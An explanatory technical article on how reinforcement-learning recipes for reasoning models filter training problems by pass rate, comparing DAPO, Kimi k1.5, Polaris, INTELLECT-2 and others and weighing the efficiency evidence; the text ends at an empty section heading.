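# Filtering training problems by pass rate: what is lost when never-solved problems are discarded

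## What does it mean to filter training problems by pass rate?

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of working before answering. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers call the score a verifiable reward when it comes from checking the final answer against a known answer or from running a test. Most of the problems come from mathematics and programming, because programs can easily check the answers.

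How useful a training problem is depends on the model. A model learns little from a problem it always solves, and the arithmetic of the training algorithm means it learns nothing from one it always gets wrong. Many training recipes therefore measure how often the model solves each problem, its pass rate, and use it to choose the training problems. Filtering by pass rate means removing the problems above a ceiling, below a floor, or both. A floor just above zero removes the never-solved problems, those on which every attempt failed.

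### One training step

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a widely used algorithm for this kind of training. In each step, the trainer draws a batch of problems, and the model writes G complete attempts, or rollouts, for each one. The G rollouts for one problem form a group. A checker marks every rollout, and GRPO converts the marks into advantages, which measure how much better or worse a rollout did than the rest of its group. The update then makes the model more likely to produce the text of rollouts with a positive advantage and less likely to produce the text of those with a negative one. The next step starts from the updated model.

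Each training step in *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses 512 problems with 16 rollouts each, for a total of 8,192 attempts of up to 20,480 tokens (words or pieces of words) each. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports that generating the attempts usually took the large majority of the time in a step.

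The checker is often simple. For mathematics it extracts the final answer and compares it with a stored one; for code it runs a set of tests. It typically pays a binary reward: 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, whether that is a wrong number, an unfinished attempt or an "I don't know". (DAPO pays +1 and −1, which leads to the same advantages, because the next calculation divides out the scale.)

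The advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose the model gets 2 of 8 rollouts right. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The same calculation for other groups of eight gives:

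| Correct rollouts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

GRPO reinforces a lone success on a hard problem very strongly, but a group's overall effect peaks when half its rollouts are correct. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that the update from one group equals its standard deviation multiplied by a term that contrasts its correct rollouts with its wrong ones. The proof leaves out the clipping and penalty terms that GRPO adds for stability.

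### Why all-wrong groups teach nothing

When all eight rollouts are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, which makes every numerator and the denominator 0. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator so that the division gives 0 instead of an error, as *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does in its version of the formula. Every rollout then has an advantage of zero, and the group adds nothing to the update. The same happens when all eight are correct, because each numerator is 1 minus a mean of 1. In both cases the rollouts take as much compute to generate as any others.

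GRPO makes wrong answers less likely only when a group contains both correct and incorrect rollouts, because the wrong answers are then compared with better ones. If a model gives eight confident wrong answers to a hard problem, it isn't penalized for them, and after the training step it is just as likely to give them again, apart from any effect of the other problems in the batch.

If the model's true chance of solving a problem is p, a group of G rollouts is unanimous, meaning all correct or all wrong, with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a group of eight, that probability is 0.8% when p is 50%, 66% when p is 5%, and 92% when p is 1%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with a record of 64 rollouts on each from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model. At G = 8, 44% of groups would be unanimous, although the model failed all 64 attempts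 on only 4.0% of the problems and solved only 7.2% on every attempt. Most unanimous groups would therefore come from problems on which the model's record is mixed. In training runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Train Less, Learn More* that more than 35% of problems yielded no correct rollout.

In the extreme case, training has no effect. When Verma trained a model on a task far beyond its reach, the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. Developers filter problems mainly to avoid this waste. If they can tell in advance which groups of rollouts will all receive the same reward, they can use those rollouts on problems that will produce an update.

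### What a pass rate measures

To predict that, developers use the pass rate, which is the number of correct rollouts divided by the number sampled. It is an estimate of p, which depends on both the problem and the model. A problem with a pass rate of zero for a small model may be trivial for a larger one, or for the same model after a week of training.

Pass rates also depend on the sampling settings. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At a low temperature, rollouts resemble one another and pass rates bunch up near 0 and 1, while a higher temperature makes unusual solutions more likely. The length limit can matter even more. In one of Verma's experiments, on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, a cap of 256 tokens cut off every rollout before it reached an answer, so the pass rate would have been zero regardless of the model's ability. With a cap of 1,024 tokens,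 only about 3% of rollouts were cut off, and the model essentially mastered the puzzle.

A solvable problem can also go unsolved by chance. If all 8 rollouts fail, we can rule out only true success rates above about 31% at 95% confidence. With 64 failed rollouts, that bound drops to about 5%. Whether a problem counts as never solved therefore depends on the number of rollouts. Pass@k measures the chance that at least one of k rollouts is correct. For a problem with a true success rate of 1%, pass@8 is about 8% and pass@128 is about 72%.

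Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, measured how unreliable the resulting labels are. Using a very small model (half a billion parameters) and 1,023 mathematics problems, they called a problem hard if its pass rate was at most 10%. They calculated that if the same model were measured twice independently, with 8 rollouts per problem, only 63% of the problems on either list of hard problems would appear on both. With 16 rollouts, the overlap would be 73%. Reaching 90% would take roughly 242 rollouts per problem, far more than most developers would want to run. Of 218 problems that had earned no reward in at least one of five training runs, 116 were solved at least once in a later evaluation with 128 rollouts per problem. The exact percentages are specific to that model and set of problems, but in general "never-solved" means "not solved in n tries by this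 model with these settings".

### Offline filters, online filters and curricula

An offline filter is applied before training. The developer runs a fixed model, often the one about to be trained, several times on every problem and keeps the problems whose pass rates fall in a chosen band. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025), for example, keeps problems with a pass rate above 0 and at most 0.8, or at most 0.4 in a stricter selection. These pass rates become outdated as the model changes. A problem solved in 0 of 8 attempts before training may become solvable later, but it has already been discarded and won't be tried again. In the experiments in *Learning-Zone Energy* (2026), the gains from such one-time filters levelled off as training went on. One remedy is to measure pass rates again during training. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) does this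 by refiltering the remaining problems with saved intermediate versions of the model.

An online filter runs inside the training loop and checks the rollouts that the current model has just generated. DAPO's version, dynamic sampling, discards all-correct and all-wrong groups and keeps drawing problems until the batch is filled with mixed groups. Discarded problems stay in the pool and can be drawn again. The compute used to generate the discarded rollouts is wasted, which is why the Motif-2 developers said they filtered beforehand. Some projects filter both before and during training, including *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a reasoning model trained across a decentralized network of machines.

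In the strict sense, a curriculum changes the order of the training problems, or how much weight each one gets, without removing any. *From SFT to RL* (2026), a study of models that look for security flaws in code, includes a curriculum that sorts the problems by pass rate and starts with the easiest. *P1-VL* (2026), which concerns models for physics olympiad problems, uses the term more loosely. Its "curriculum" starts with problems whose pass rate is below 0.7 and then lowers that ceiling in stages, so it is a filter that tightens over time.

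Methods treat a never-solved problem very differently. DAPO leaves it out of one update, Kimi k1.5 (a model from Moonshot AI) samples it more often than any other problem, and Polaris, an open training recipe, keeps it but removes problems the model always solves.

### Three kinds of unsolved problem

A problem can have a pass rate of zero for different reasons. The problem may be sound and its stored answer correct, but the model has not solved it yet. The problem may be unanswerable, like a question about when a train arrives that leaves out the train's speed. Or the stored answer may be wrong, or the checker may reject correct answers, in which case a model can solve the problem every time and still score 0.

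*P1-VL* notes that a pass rate of 0.0 can mean either hard reasoning or a malformed question, but recipes often treat the two cases the same way. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) presents GURU, a training set covering six domains. Its developers dropped every problem that a strong model failed in all 16 runs, on the grounds that such a problem is often "ambiguous, incorrectly labeled, or inherently unsuitable for RL training". Using a stronger model than the one being trained makes this inference more reliable, since its failures are more likely to point to a defect, but the filter still removes problems that are merely very hard.

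In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that most of the programming tasks a model never solved were defective. They audited SWE-Gym, a collection of repair tasks from real software projects in which hidden tests decide the reward. Two AI models checked each test for requirements missing from the task description, and a test counted as defective only if it rejected an alternative fix that followed the description. In a sample of 512 tasks, a model with 9 billion parameters failed 77 on all eight attempts. Of those 77, 57 (74%) had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks the model sometimes solved. Some tests called a private function that the description never names, or required the exact wording of a message. For one task, adding a sentence that stated the missing requirement raised the model's successes from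 0 of 8 attempts to 7 of 8.

Those figures probably overstate the problem for mathematics, where a short answer leaves less room for unstated requirements. But mathematical checkers also reject correct answers. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong answer in mathematics, but on average they recognize only 86% to 93% of correct ones. The errors also tend to cluster within a group of rollouts, although shared difficulty may partly explain this. If the checker cannot read the notation a model usually uses, it may mark all eight rollouts wrong.

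During training in the SWE-Gym experiments, the model sometimes solved some of the sound tasks it had failed in all eight earlier attempts, but it almost never solved the never-solved tasks with faulty tests. The average reward was 7.6% on the never-solved tasks that had passed the audit and 0.8% on those with faulty tests, measured in separate sets of runs.

Few would object to discarding a problem whose stored answer is wrong, but discarding sound problems that the model has not yet solved is disputed. Doing so saves rollouts that would mostly have produced no update. It also removes problems at or beyond the limit of the model's ability, from which it might have learned either to find a solution or to recognize that it should decline to answer. It is far from certain that the model would have learned to decline, because a binary reward gives "I don't know" the same 0 as a wrong answer,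 so keeping the problem would not by itself reward declining. The gains and losses from discarding never-solved problems therefore depend both on the choice of training problems and on the separate choice of how to reward each kind of answer.

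## Which published recipes really discard never-solved problems?

Several recipes, including INTELLECT-2 and Motif-2, delete never-solved problems before training starts and don't test them again. Three of the best-known recipes, DAPO, Kimi k1.5 and Polaris, don't do this. Other recipes remove a problem only temporarily, or only if a stronger model also fails to solve it. How much a rule discards depends mostly on which model attempts the problems and whether failed problems are retested.

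### DAPO skips the problem for one update

*DAPO* writes its filter into the training objective, as a constraint on each group of G rollouts:

$$0 < \text{number of correct rollouts} < G$$

With G = 16, the trainer uses a group in the update if between 1 and 15 of its rollouts are correct. It collects these mixed groups in a buffer and draws further batches from the full dataset until the buffer is full. It updates the model only then, so every group in a buffer comes from the same version of the model.

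Skipped problems stay in the dataset, so the current model tries them again whenever they are drawn. If its true chance of solving a problem is 1%, a group of 16 attempts has about a 15% chance of containing at least one success, which lets the problem enter an update. At a true chance of 0.1%, this falls to about 1.6%. DAPO therefore has no fixed cut-off, but the model trains less often on harder problems.

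The developers justified the rule by pointing to problems the model solved on all 16 attempts. These became more common as training went on, which left fewer useful groups in each batch and made the updates noisier. The same rule excluded all-wrong groups, but the developers didn't argue for that separately.

DAPO's constraint depends only on the number of correct answers, so it drops an all-wrong group even when the rewards within it differ. They can differ because DAPO also subtracts a penalty from rollouts longer than 16,384 tokens, so two wrong rollouts of different lengths can earn different rewards. If such a group were kept, it could produce an update that favors shorter wrong rollouts.

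### Kimi k1.5 samples it most

The technical report *Kimi k1.5* (2025) describes a pass-rate filter used almost entirely to remove easy problems. Before reinforcement learning, a fine-tuned version of the model attempted every problem ten times at a fairly high temperature. The developers used the pass rates to remove most of the trivial problems, and they don't describe removing any hard ones.

During training they combined two sampling methods. The first is a curriculum that moves from easier problems to harder ones, using the grade and difficulty labels that came with the data. They reasoned that a model early in training produces few correct answers to very hard problems, so compute spent on them is mostly wasted. The second method tracks the model's success rate s on each problem and samples the problem with probability proportional to 1 − s. A never-solved problem has a weight of 1,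 so it is sampled ten times as often as one solved nine times in ten, which has a weight of 0.1. Taken literally, the formula gives an always-solved problem a weight of zero.

A model often learns little from a problem even when training samples it. Kimi k1.5 uses a different algorithm from GRPO, but it also subtracts the group's mean reward, so when every rollout is wrong, the correctness reward doesn't favor any of them over the others. After an initial phase, training adds a length reward. Wrong rollouts shorter than the midpoint between the shortest and longest rollouts get 0, and longer ones get progressively less, down to −0.5 before weighting. Until the model first solves such a problem, it mainly learns from it to write shorter wrong answers.

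Other developers have run into the same side effect. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report on NVIDIA's reasoning models, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at first gave a reward of −1 to programming solutions whose reasoning switched between languages, which hurt the model's coding. They suspect that in groups with no success, the penalty made a wrong answer in a single language the highest-scoring response, and they replaced the −1 with 0. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* excludes answers its checker couldn't parse from the update, because they caused similar trouble once a length penalty was added. In all these cases the unwanted training signal comes from the reward, and the choice of problems only determines how often the model receives it.

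### Kimi's filter for guessable answers

A binary reward gives a lucky guess the same score as a sound solution. The Kimi developers noticed that some hard problems have simple answers that a model can reach through faulty reasoning, so they changed how they chose problems.

They first excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions. For the remaining general question-answering tasks, they asked a model to guess the answer without any reasoning steps. If it guessed correctly within 8 tries, they removed the question. They report that 8 tries caught most of the easily gamed questions.

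If a guess has a 50% chance of being right, a question survives the filter only 0.4% of the time, because all 8 independent guesses must be wrong. At 25%, the chance of guessing a four-option question correctly, it survives 10% of the time, and at 10% it survives 43% of the time. The filter therefore removes most questions that have only a few plausible answers, but is much weaker when a guess rarely succeeds.

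Kimi's test is unusual because it targets problems that the model can answer correctly by guessing. A pass-rate filter cannot distinguish a problem that the model solves one time in eight from one that it guesses correctly one time in eight, and would keep both. Kimi's test removes many of the guessable ones, which leaves fewer problems where a guess is likely to be rewarded. It does not change the reward itself.

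### Polaris and Nemotron 3 Nano remove only the easy end

*POLARIS* (An, Xie and colleagues, 2025) has the model attempt each problem eight times before training and discards only the problems the model solves every time, so never-solved problems are kept. Applied to DeepScaleR, a public set of about 40,000 mathematics problems, this rule left 26,000, with hard problems outnumbering easy ones. Keeping only problems solved at most four times in eight trained the model less well.

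An and colleagues remove more problems as the model improves. During training, they record its latest accuracy on each problem, and at the end of each phase they remove the problems with accuracy above 0.9. With eight rollouts per problem, a single group exceeds that threshold only if all eight answers are correct, since seven correct answers give 0.875.

A buffer of earlier successes can also change what happens when the model fails every attempt at a problem in a batch. When the model solves a problem, the trainer stores a correct rollout. If the model fails all eight attempts at that problem in a later epoch (a full pass through the data), the trainer replaces one of the failed rollouts with the stored one. The group then has one success in eight, which is enough to produce an update. The buffer can't help with a problem the model has never solved, because there is no correct rollout to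 store.

The other mechanism replaces groups that carry no signal. The Polaris trainer overwrites all-correct and all-wrong groups with copies of mixed groups chosen at random from the same batch, whereas DAPO would draw new problems. Copying requires no extra rollouts, but some problems count twice in the update.

Polaris keeps never-solved problems in the dataset, and the model generates eight rollouts for each one every time it comes up. But until the model first solves a problem, another one takes its place in the update. The effect on that update is the same as under DAPO's constraint.

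*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), also from NVIDIA, describes a filter that removes problems the model always solves but sets no minimum pass rate. The developers measured pass rates with the fine-tuned model before filtering. They then chose problems so that the pass rates in each batch followed a bell curve, whose center moved steadily from easy problems to hard ones during training. Problems with very low pass rates therefore came up mostly towards the end, when the model was strongest. When progress levelled off, the developers measured the pass rates again with the best model so far and built a new curriculum from them. A problem with an initial pass rate of zero could then get a higher one.

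### Polaris V2 filters by overlap between right and wrong solutions

For *POLARIS V2* (2026), the successor to Polaris, An, Li and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter model attempt each of about 106,000 problems eight times. They discarded problems that were too easy or that their checker couldn't mark reliably, which left 14,000. They don't state a separate rule for problems the model never solved.

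The model marks the important intermediate results in its working, and the trainer collects the ones that appear in correct solutions. A wrong solution that reaches some of the same results earns up to half the reward for a correct one. After about 300 steps, when training had stalled, the team removed the problems whose right and wrong solutions had little in common.

Their explanation concerns how GRPO assigns credit. Suppose a correct solution takes steps A, B, C and D, and a wrong one takes A, B, C and E. The algorithm reinforces A, B and C in the first solution and suppresses them in the second, so the effects roughly cancel and most of the update falls on the choice between D and E. If the solutions share no steps, the algorithm reinforces all of one and suppresses all of the other, without singling out the mistake.

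This comparison needs at least one correct solution, so it cannot rank a never-solved problem. It can also remove a problem with a middling pass rate, which every filter based on pass rates alone would keep.

### Recipes that remove the problem before training

*INTELLECT-2* discards never-solved problems. Its developers kept only problems that the starting model solved one to four times in eight attempts. They call the share of successful attempts "pass@8", which is not the usual meaning of the term. They tested the rule on DeepScaleR with the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. The Polaris team used the same dataset and model but reached the opposite conclusion about problems the model never solved in eight attempts. Neither team's trials show which conclusion is right, because the INTELLECT-2 team introduced a minimum and a maximum pass rate together, while the Polaris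 team tested different maximums and no minimum.

*Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* measured pass rates with only five attempts per problem, using the version of the model from just before reinforcement learning. It kept mathematics problems with a pass rate above 0 and at most 0.8, which means one to four successes in five. Programming problems went through the same process. For instruction-following tasks, the upper limit was 0.4, which means one or two successes. The mathematics and programming problems came from the GURU dataset, which lists a larger model's pass rate for each problem, and an earlier filtering step had already removed those the larger model never solved.

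With so few attempts, a filter like this will remove many problems that the model can sometimes solve. If the true success rate is 10%, all attempts fail 59% of the time with five attempts, 43% with eight, and 19% with sixteen. When every attempt fails, DAPO skips the problem for one turn, while Motif-2's rule removes it from the dataset.

*Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* presents SR²AM, an agent that can search the web and run code. The developers trained the first version on problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. The second version started from a stronger model, so they narrowed the band to between 1 and 6 successes in 8 attempts. They note that the filter doesn't always need all the attempts. For example, one success is enough to show that the pass rate is above zero.

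They treated web questions differently because full attempts with a search engine are expensive. A separate model answered each question 32 times from memory, and the developers kept the questions it got right less than 30% of the time. The rule sets no minimum, so it keeps questions the model never answered correctly. That makes sense for a search agent, since it may easily look up an answer that a model can't recall. If the agent also fails every attempt at a question, that group of attempts may still produce an update, because a wrong answer in the required format gets a reward of 0.2 and a badly formatted one gets less.

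SR²AM's developers trained its second version for 160 steps, then used the improved model to filter more data for the last 40 steps. This data came from the part of the collection they had not yet filtered. They don't describe retesting problems that failed the first time.

Outside mathematics and code, *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) excludes all-wrong examples when training Rita, a model that locates objects in images, and gives other hard examples less weight. The developers first tried training only on examples that the fine-tuned model failed, which they regarded as established practice in work on reasoning, but this did worse than random sampling. INTELLECT-2 and Motif-2 do the opposite of that practice, so there is no single convention to copy.

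Never-solved problems can also be lost earlier, during supervised fine-tuning, because the model learns by imitating worked solutions and a problem with no correct solution leaves it nothing to imitate. For one programming dataset at this stage, the Motif-2 developers kept only problems solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, and kept only the solutions that passed the tests. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, lists accuracy checks on mathematics and code among the filters for its fine-tuning data, although each stage of filtering removed at most about 1% of the examples.

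### Recipes that let some problems back in

For mathematics, Wang and colleagues filter at the end of each epoch. They use the training rollouts to remove problems that the model solved on every attempt or on none. A removed problem that the model never solved then has a 10% chance of returning, because later updates in the same epoch may have taught the model to solve it. One that it always solved has a 1% chance, in case the model has forgotten how. They present the method as an alternative to dynamic sampling that uses less compute.

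With a 10% chance of returning each epoch, a removed problem is unlikely to come back if training lasts only a few epochs. The 8-billion-parameter model trained in three stages of 100 to 200 steps, with 128 problems per step, on a set of between 14,000 and 18,000 problems. By a rough count, it went through the data only a few times. Even with five chances to return, a problem would come back only 41% of the time, so most of the hard problems removed early probably stayed out.

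*S²R* (2025), which trains models to check and correct their own answers, repeats the test more often. In each round of training, the model attempts each problem several times, for example eight, and the developers keep the problems whose accuracy falls within a set range. Their results were most stable with a range of 0.1 to 0.7, or one to five successes in eight attempts. Because they measure accuracy again in each round, a problem excluded in one round can qualify in the next.

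Some developers take more care to bring back easy problems than hard ones. *MiMo* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from Xiaomi, describes training with dynamic sampling, which became slow as the model learned to solve more of the problems. Permanently removing the always-solved problems would have fixed this, but it made training unstable in early tests. The developers instead moved them to a separate pool, which the trainer had a 10% chance of drawing from. They describe no such pool for never-solved problems.

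### Recipes that rely on a stronger model's failures

Some filters measure the zero pass rate with a model other than the one being trained. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, the paper behind GURU, describes a filter in which a weaker and a stronger model each attempted every problem 16 times. The developers removed a problem if the weaker model solved it at least 15 times, the stronger model never solved it, or the weaker model solved it more often than the stronger one. They found that the last pattern was often a sign of a wrong stored answer, which the weaker model may have memorized.

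These rules don't remove a problem just because the weaker model never solves it. A zero can even count in the problem's favor, because the developers treat the gap between the two models' pass rates as a sign of how much there is to learn. In science, where they trusted the data and the checker less, they kept only problems with a gap of at least 0.5. For example, a problem just qualifies if the weaker model never solves it and the stronger one solves it half the time, but not if their pass rates are 40% and 80%.

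Wang and colleagues use a similar rule for programming. They removed problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved on all eight attempts and problems that the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-0528 failed on all eight. For repairs to real software, they kept a task only if at least one of eight attempts by DeepSeek-R1-0528 bore some resemblance to the correct fix. Before filtering their mathematics problems by epoch, they had DeepSeek-R1 attempt each one up to eight times and kept it only if the most common answer matched the stored one. They did this to catch errors from scanning and parsing, but the test also removes sound problems that DeepSeek-R1 usually gets wrong.

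NVIDIA used DeepSeek-R1-0528, which was initially the stronger model, to determine which programming problems were too hard for its 14-billion-parameter model. After training, the smaller model scored 77.5 on LiveCodeBench v5, a test of competitive programming, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 74.8. By then, the smaller model may well have been able to solve some of the discarded problems.

### The rules side by side

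The table shows how each recipe treats problems that are never solved and problems that are always solved. Pass rates are for the model being trained or its starting version, unless the table names another model.

| Recipe | Problem at 0% | Problem at 100% | When developers measure the pass rate | Can a dropped problem return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | Skips it for this update | Skips it for this update | At every draw, 16 rollouts | Yes, at any later draw |
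| *Kimi k1.5* | Gives it the highest sampling weight | Removes most at the start; later gives it zero weight | Before training, 10 attempts; then throughout | No route described |
| *POLARIS* | Keeps it, but fills its place in the update | Removes it | Before training and during each phase, 8 rollouts | No route described |
| *POLARIS V2* | States no rule | Removes it as too easy | Before training, 8 rollouts; later compares solutions | No route described |
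| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | Keeps it, mostly for late in training | Removes it | Before training and when progress stalls | No route described |
| *MiMo* | Skips it for this update | Moves it to a pool with a 10% chance of a draw | During training | Yes |
| *INTELLECT-2* | Removes it | Removes it | Before training, 8 attempts; also filters during training | Not after the first filter |
| *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* | Removes it | Removes it | Before training, 5 attempts | No |
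| SR²AM | Removes it, except for web questions | Removes it | Before training, 16 or 8 attempts; 32 by another model for web questions | No route described |
| *S²R* | Removes it for this round | Removes it for this round | In every round, for example 8 attempts | Yes, in a later round |
| Nemotron-Cascade, mathematics | Removes it after the epoch | Removes it after the epoch | In every epoch, 8 rollouts | Yes, with a chance of 10% (hard) or 1% (easy) |
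| Nemotron-Cascade, programming | Removes it if DeepSeek-R1-0528 also scores 0 of 8 | Removes it if a 7-billion-parameter model scores 8 of 8 | Before training | No |
| GURU | Removes it if the stronger model scores 0 of 16 | Removes it if the weaker model scores 15 or 16 of 16 | Before training | No |

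## How much training efficiency does filtering buy?

Filtering usually speeds up training, but the main published comparisons don't show how much of the gain comes from removing never-solved problems. Nearly all of them also remove always-solved problems, and several change other parts of the training. The best-known result is a gain of eight points on a mathematics test. In a comparison where filtered and unfiltered training used the same number of rollouts, filtering cut the time per step by a quarter to a third and made little difference to accuracy.

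### Where a gain can come from

With a binary reward, an all-wrong group adds nothing to the update, so removing it can't by itself improve the update. Any benefit must come from drawing another problem instead, skipping the update calculations for those rollouts, or, with an offline filter, not generating them at all.

Dynamic sampling replaces unanimous groups by drawing more problems. If a fraction u of all groups is unanimous, the trainer must draw about B/(1 − u) groups to fill a batch with B mixed ones. Bay and Yearick calculated that u is 44% for Big-Math, which means drawing about 1.8 times as many groups as the update uses.

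In return, the update is less noisy. If only 41% of the groups in a batch of 512 are mixed, an unfiltered update is based on about 210 groups, and its random error is about √(512/210) = 1.56 times as large as with 512 mixed groups. *DAPO* also mentions that groups with zero advantage shrink the update. That probably matters less, because DAPO's optimizer, AdamW, rescales each update according to the size of recent ones.

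A trainer could get the same 512 mixed groups without a filter by drawing about 1,250 groups, since the unanimous ones contribute nothing. A fair test of dynamic sampling therefore gives both runs the same number of rollouts or the same hours, because the filtered run gets more data when both runs have the same number of updates. A test of removing never-solved problems must also treat always-solved problems the same way in both runs.

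### DAPO's eight points

The developers of *DAPO* trained Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, averaging over 32 attempts at each. They started from plain GRPO and added five changes one after another:

| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + leave cut-off answers out of the update | 36 |
| + Clip-Higher (let unlikely tokens gain probability faster) | 38 |
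| + penalize very long answers | 41 |
| + give every token equal weight | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

Dynamic sampling brought the largest single gain, eight points, or about two and a half of the 30 problems. But the developers added it to a system that already had the other four changes, and the gain could have been different in another order. In particular, its effect overlaps with that of Clip-Higher, which they introduced because the rollouts in some groups had become nearly identical, and identical rollouts earn identical rewards. Without Clip-Higher, dynamic sampling would have had more unanimous groups to replace, so it might have gained more. It might also have gained less, if the model's rollouts had become too similar to learn much from. To separate the effects, the developers would have had to train with and without each change in several combinations, and repeat the runs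 because scores vary between them.

The table gives only scores, not the number of rollouts each run used. Dynamic sampling uses more rollouts per update, and there is no unfiltered run with a larger batch to compare with. The developers report that in a separate comparison, dynamic sampling reached the same performance in fewer steps and didn't change the total training time much. They say this is because each step has to wait for the longest rollouts anyway, so the extra ones add little time.

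The result also doesn't show how much of the eight points comes from each type of group, because the rule drops all-correct and all-wrong groups together. A version of DAPO that dropped only the all-correct groups would have shown how much dropping the all-wrong groups contributes.

### Comparisons that count the rollouts

Zhang and colleagues, who developed an alternative method called AERO, ran GRPO and DAPO with the same budget of 16 rollouts per problem. The scores below are accuracies averaged over eight attempts at each test problem.

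| Model and task | GRPO score | DAPO score | GRPO minutes per step | DAPO minutes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, mathematics | 34.01% | 34.05% | 34.3 | 26.1 |
| 7 billion parameters, mathematics | 46.9% | 47.5% | 21.5 | 15.8 |
| 7 billion parameters, programming | 23.8% | 25.2% | 11.7 | 7.8 |

DAPO's steps took 24%, 27% and 34% less time than GRPO's. Generating the rollouts took the same amount of compute under both methods, so the saving came from the update, where the trainer could leave out rollouts that would have had no effect. DAPO's accuracy was between 0.04 and 1.4 points higher. Zhang and colleagues tested whether AERO's lead over each method was significant but didn't test DAPO's lead over GRPO, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Their DAPO runs also included the method's change to clipping, so the gains can't be attributed to the filter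 alone.

During training, the share of problems with no correct rollout was slightly higher under DAPO than under GRPO (34.5% against 33.6% for the smaller mathematics model, and 24.9% against 24.4% for the larger one). DAPO's filtering therefore didn't help either model solve more of its hardest problems.

*ReNCE* (Zhang and Stratos, 2026) compared DAPO with GRPO on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, using six mathematics benchmarks. DAPO averaged 61.8% after 80 rounds of rollouts, and GRPO averaged 60.3% after 200. Each DAPO round draws extra problems to fill its batch, but DAPO still needed fewer rollouts in total if fewer than 60% of its groups were unanimous. This is better evidence of a saving in rollouts than DAPO's own table, but it doesn't separate the filter's effect from that of DAPO's other changes. The DAPO run also updated the model 16 times per round, while the GRPO run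 updated it only 4 times, because GRPO did worse with more updates.

### A result against dynamic sampling

In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, Lian (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the Countdown arithmetic puzzle, with groups of eight, and found that dynamic sampling made training worse. Accuracy peaked around step 75 and then fell behind training without dynamic sampling, and each step took over 25% more computation time. DAPO without dynamic sampling had the best or joint-best score on all four of the study's benchmarks. It scored 53.3% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, compared with 50.8% for GRPO. The benchmark results don't include a model trained with dynamic sampling, so the evidence that it lowers accuracy comes from the training curves.

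This probably wasn't a test of DAPO's rule, which keeps or drops whole groups. Lian's explanation is that dynamic sampling may remove all the correct answers to a problem and then calculate advantages from the remaining wrong ones, so that training reinforces the best of the wrong answers. With a binary reward, this can't happen under DAPO's rule, because the trainer drops any group that contains only wrong answers. In the groups it keeps, the correct answers stay and every wrong answer scores below the mean.

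Either the experiment used a different rule, or it used DAPO's rule and the explanation is mistaken. The second is possible, since Lian worked with verl, the training library that DAPO's developers used. Either way, the result comes from one small model and one puzzle, and it doesn't separate easy problems from hard ones. The extra computation time is easier to believe, because generating rollouts that are then discarded always takes time.

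### How much time the extra rollouts take

The time that filtering adds depends heavily on the software. *MiMo* measured it on 256 processors over five training steps, during which about 41% of groups passed the filter. A simple version of dynamic sampling made each step take 2.45 times as long. But without the filter only 41% of each batch was useful, so the two methods processed almost the same number of useful groups per hour (2.45 × 0.41 ≈ 1).

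The simple version wastes time because it generates whole batches and waits for each one to finish. When 41% of groups are mixed, it needs three batches to fill one, which produces about 23% more mixed groups than needed (the measured surplus was 22%). The MiMo team wrote a scheduler that starts a new rollout as soon as a processor is free, grades answers while others are still being generated, and stops when it has enough mixed groups. This made filtered steps 2.29 times as fast, though still about 7% slower than unfiltered ones.

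With that scheduler, dynamic sampling produced more than twice as many useful groups per hour as the unfiltered run. Part of the advantage comes from the scheduling, which would probably speed up unfiltered training too, since it made the team's test runs, which use no filter, 1.96 times as fast.

Stopping early can bias training toward problems with short answers if the trainer takes the first rollouts to finish. To avoid this, the MiMo scheduler accepts groups in the order they started and waits for any that began before the last one it needs.

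### The gain from removing easy problems

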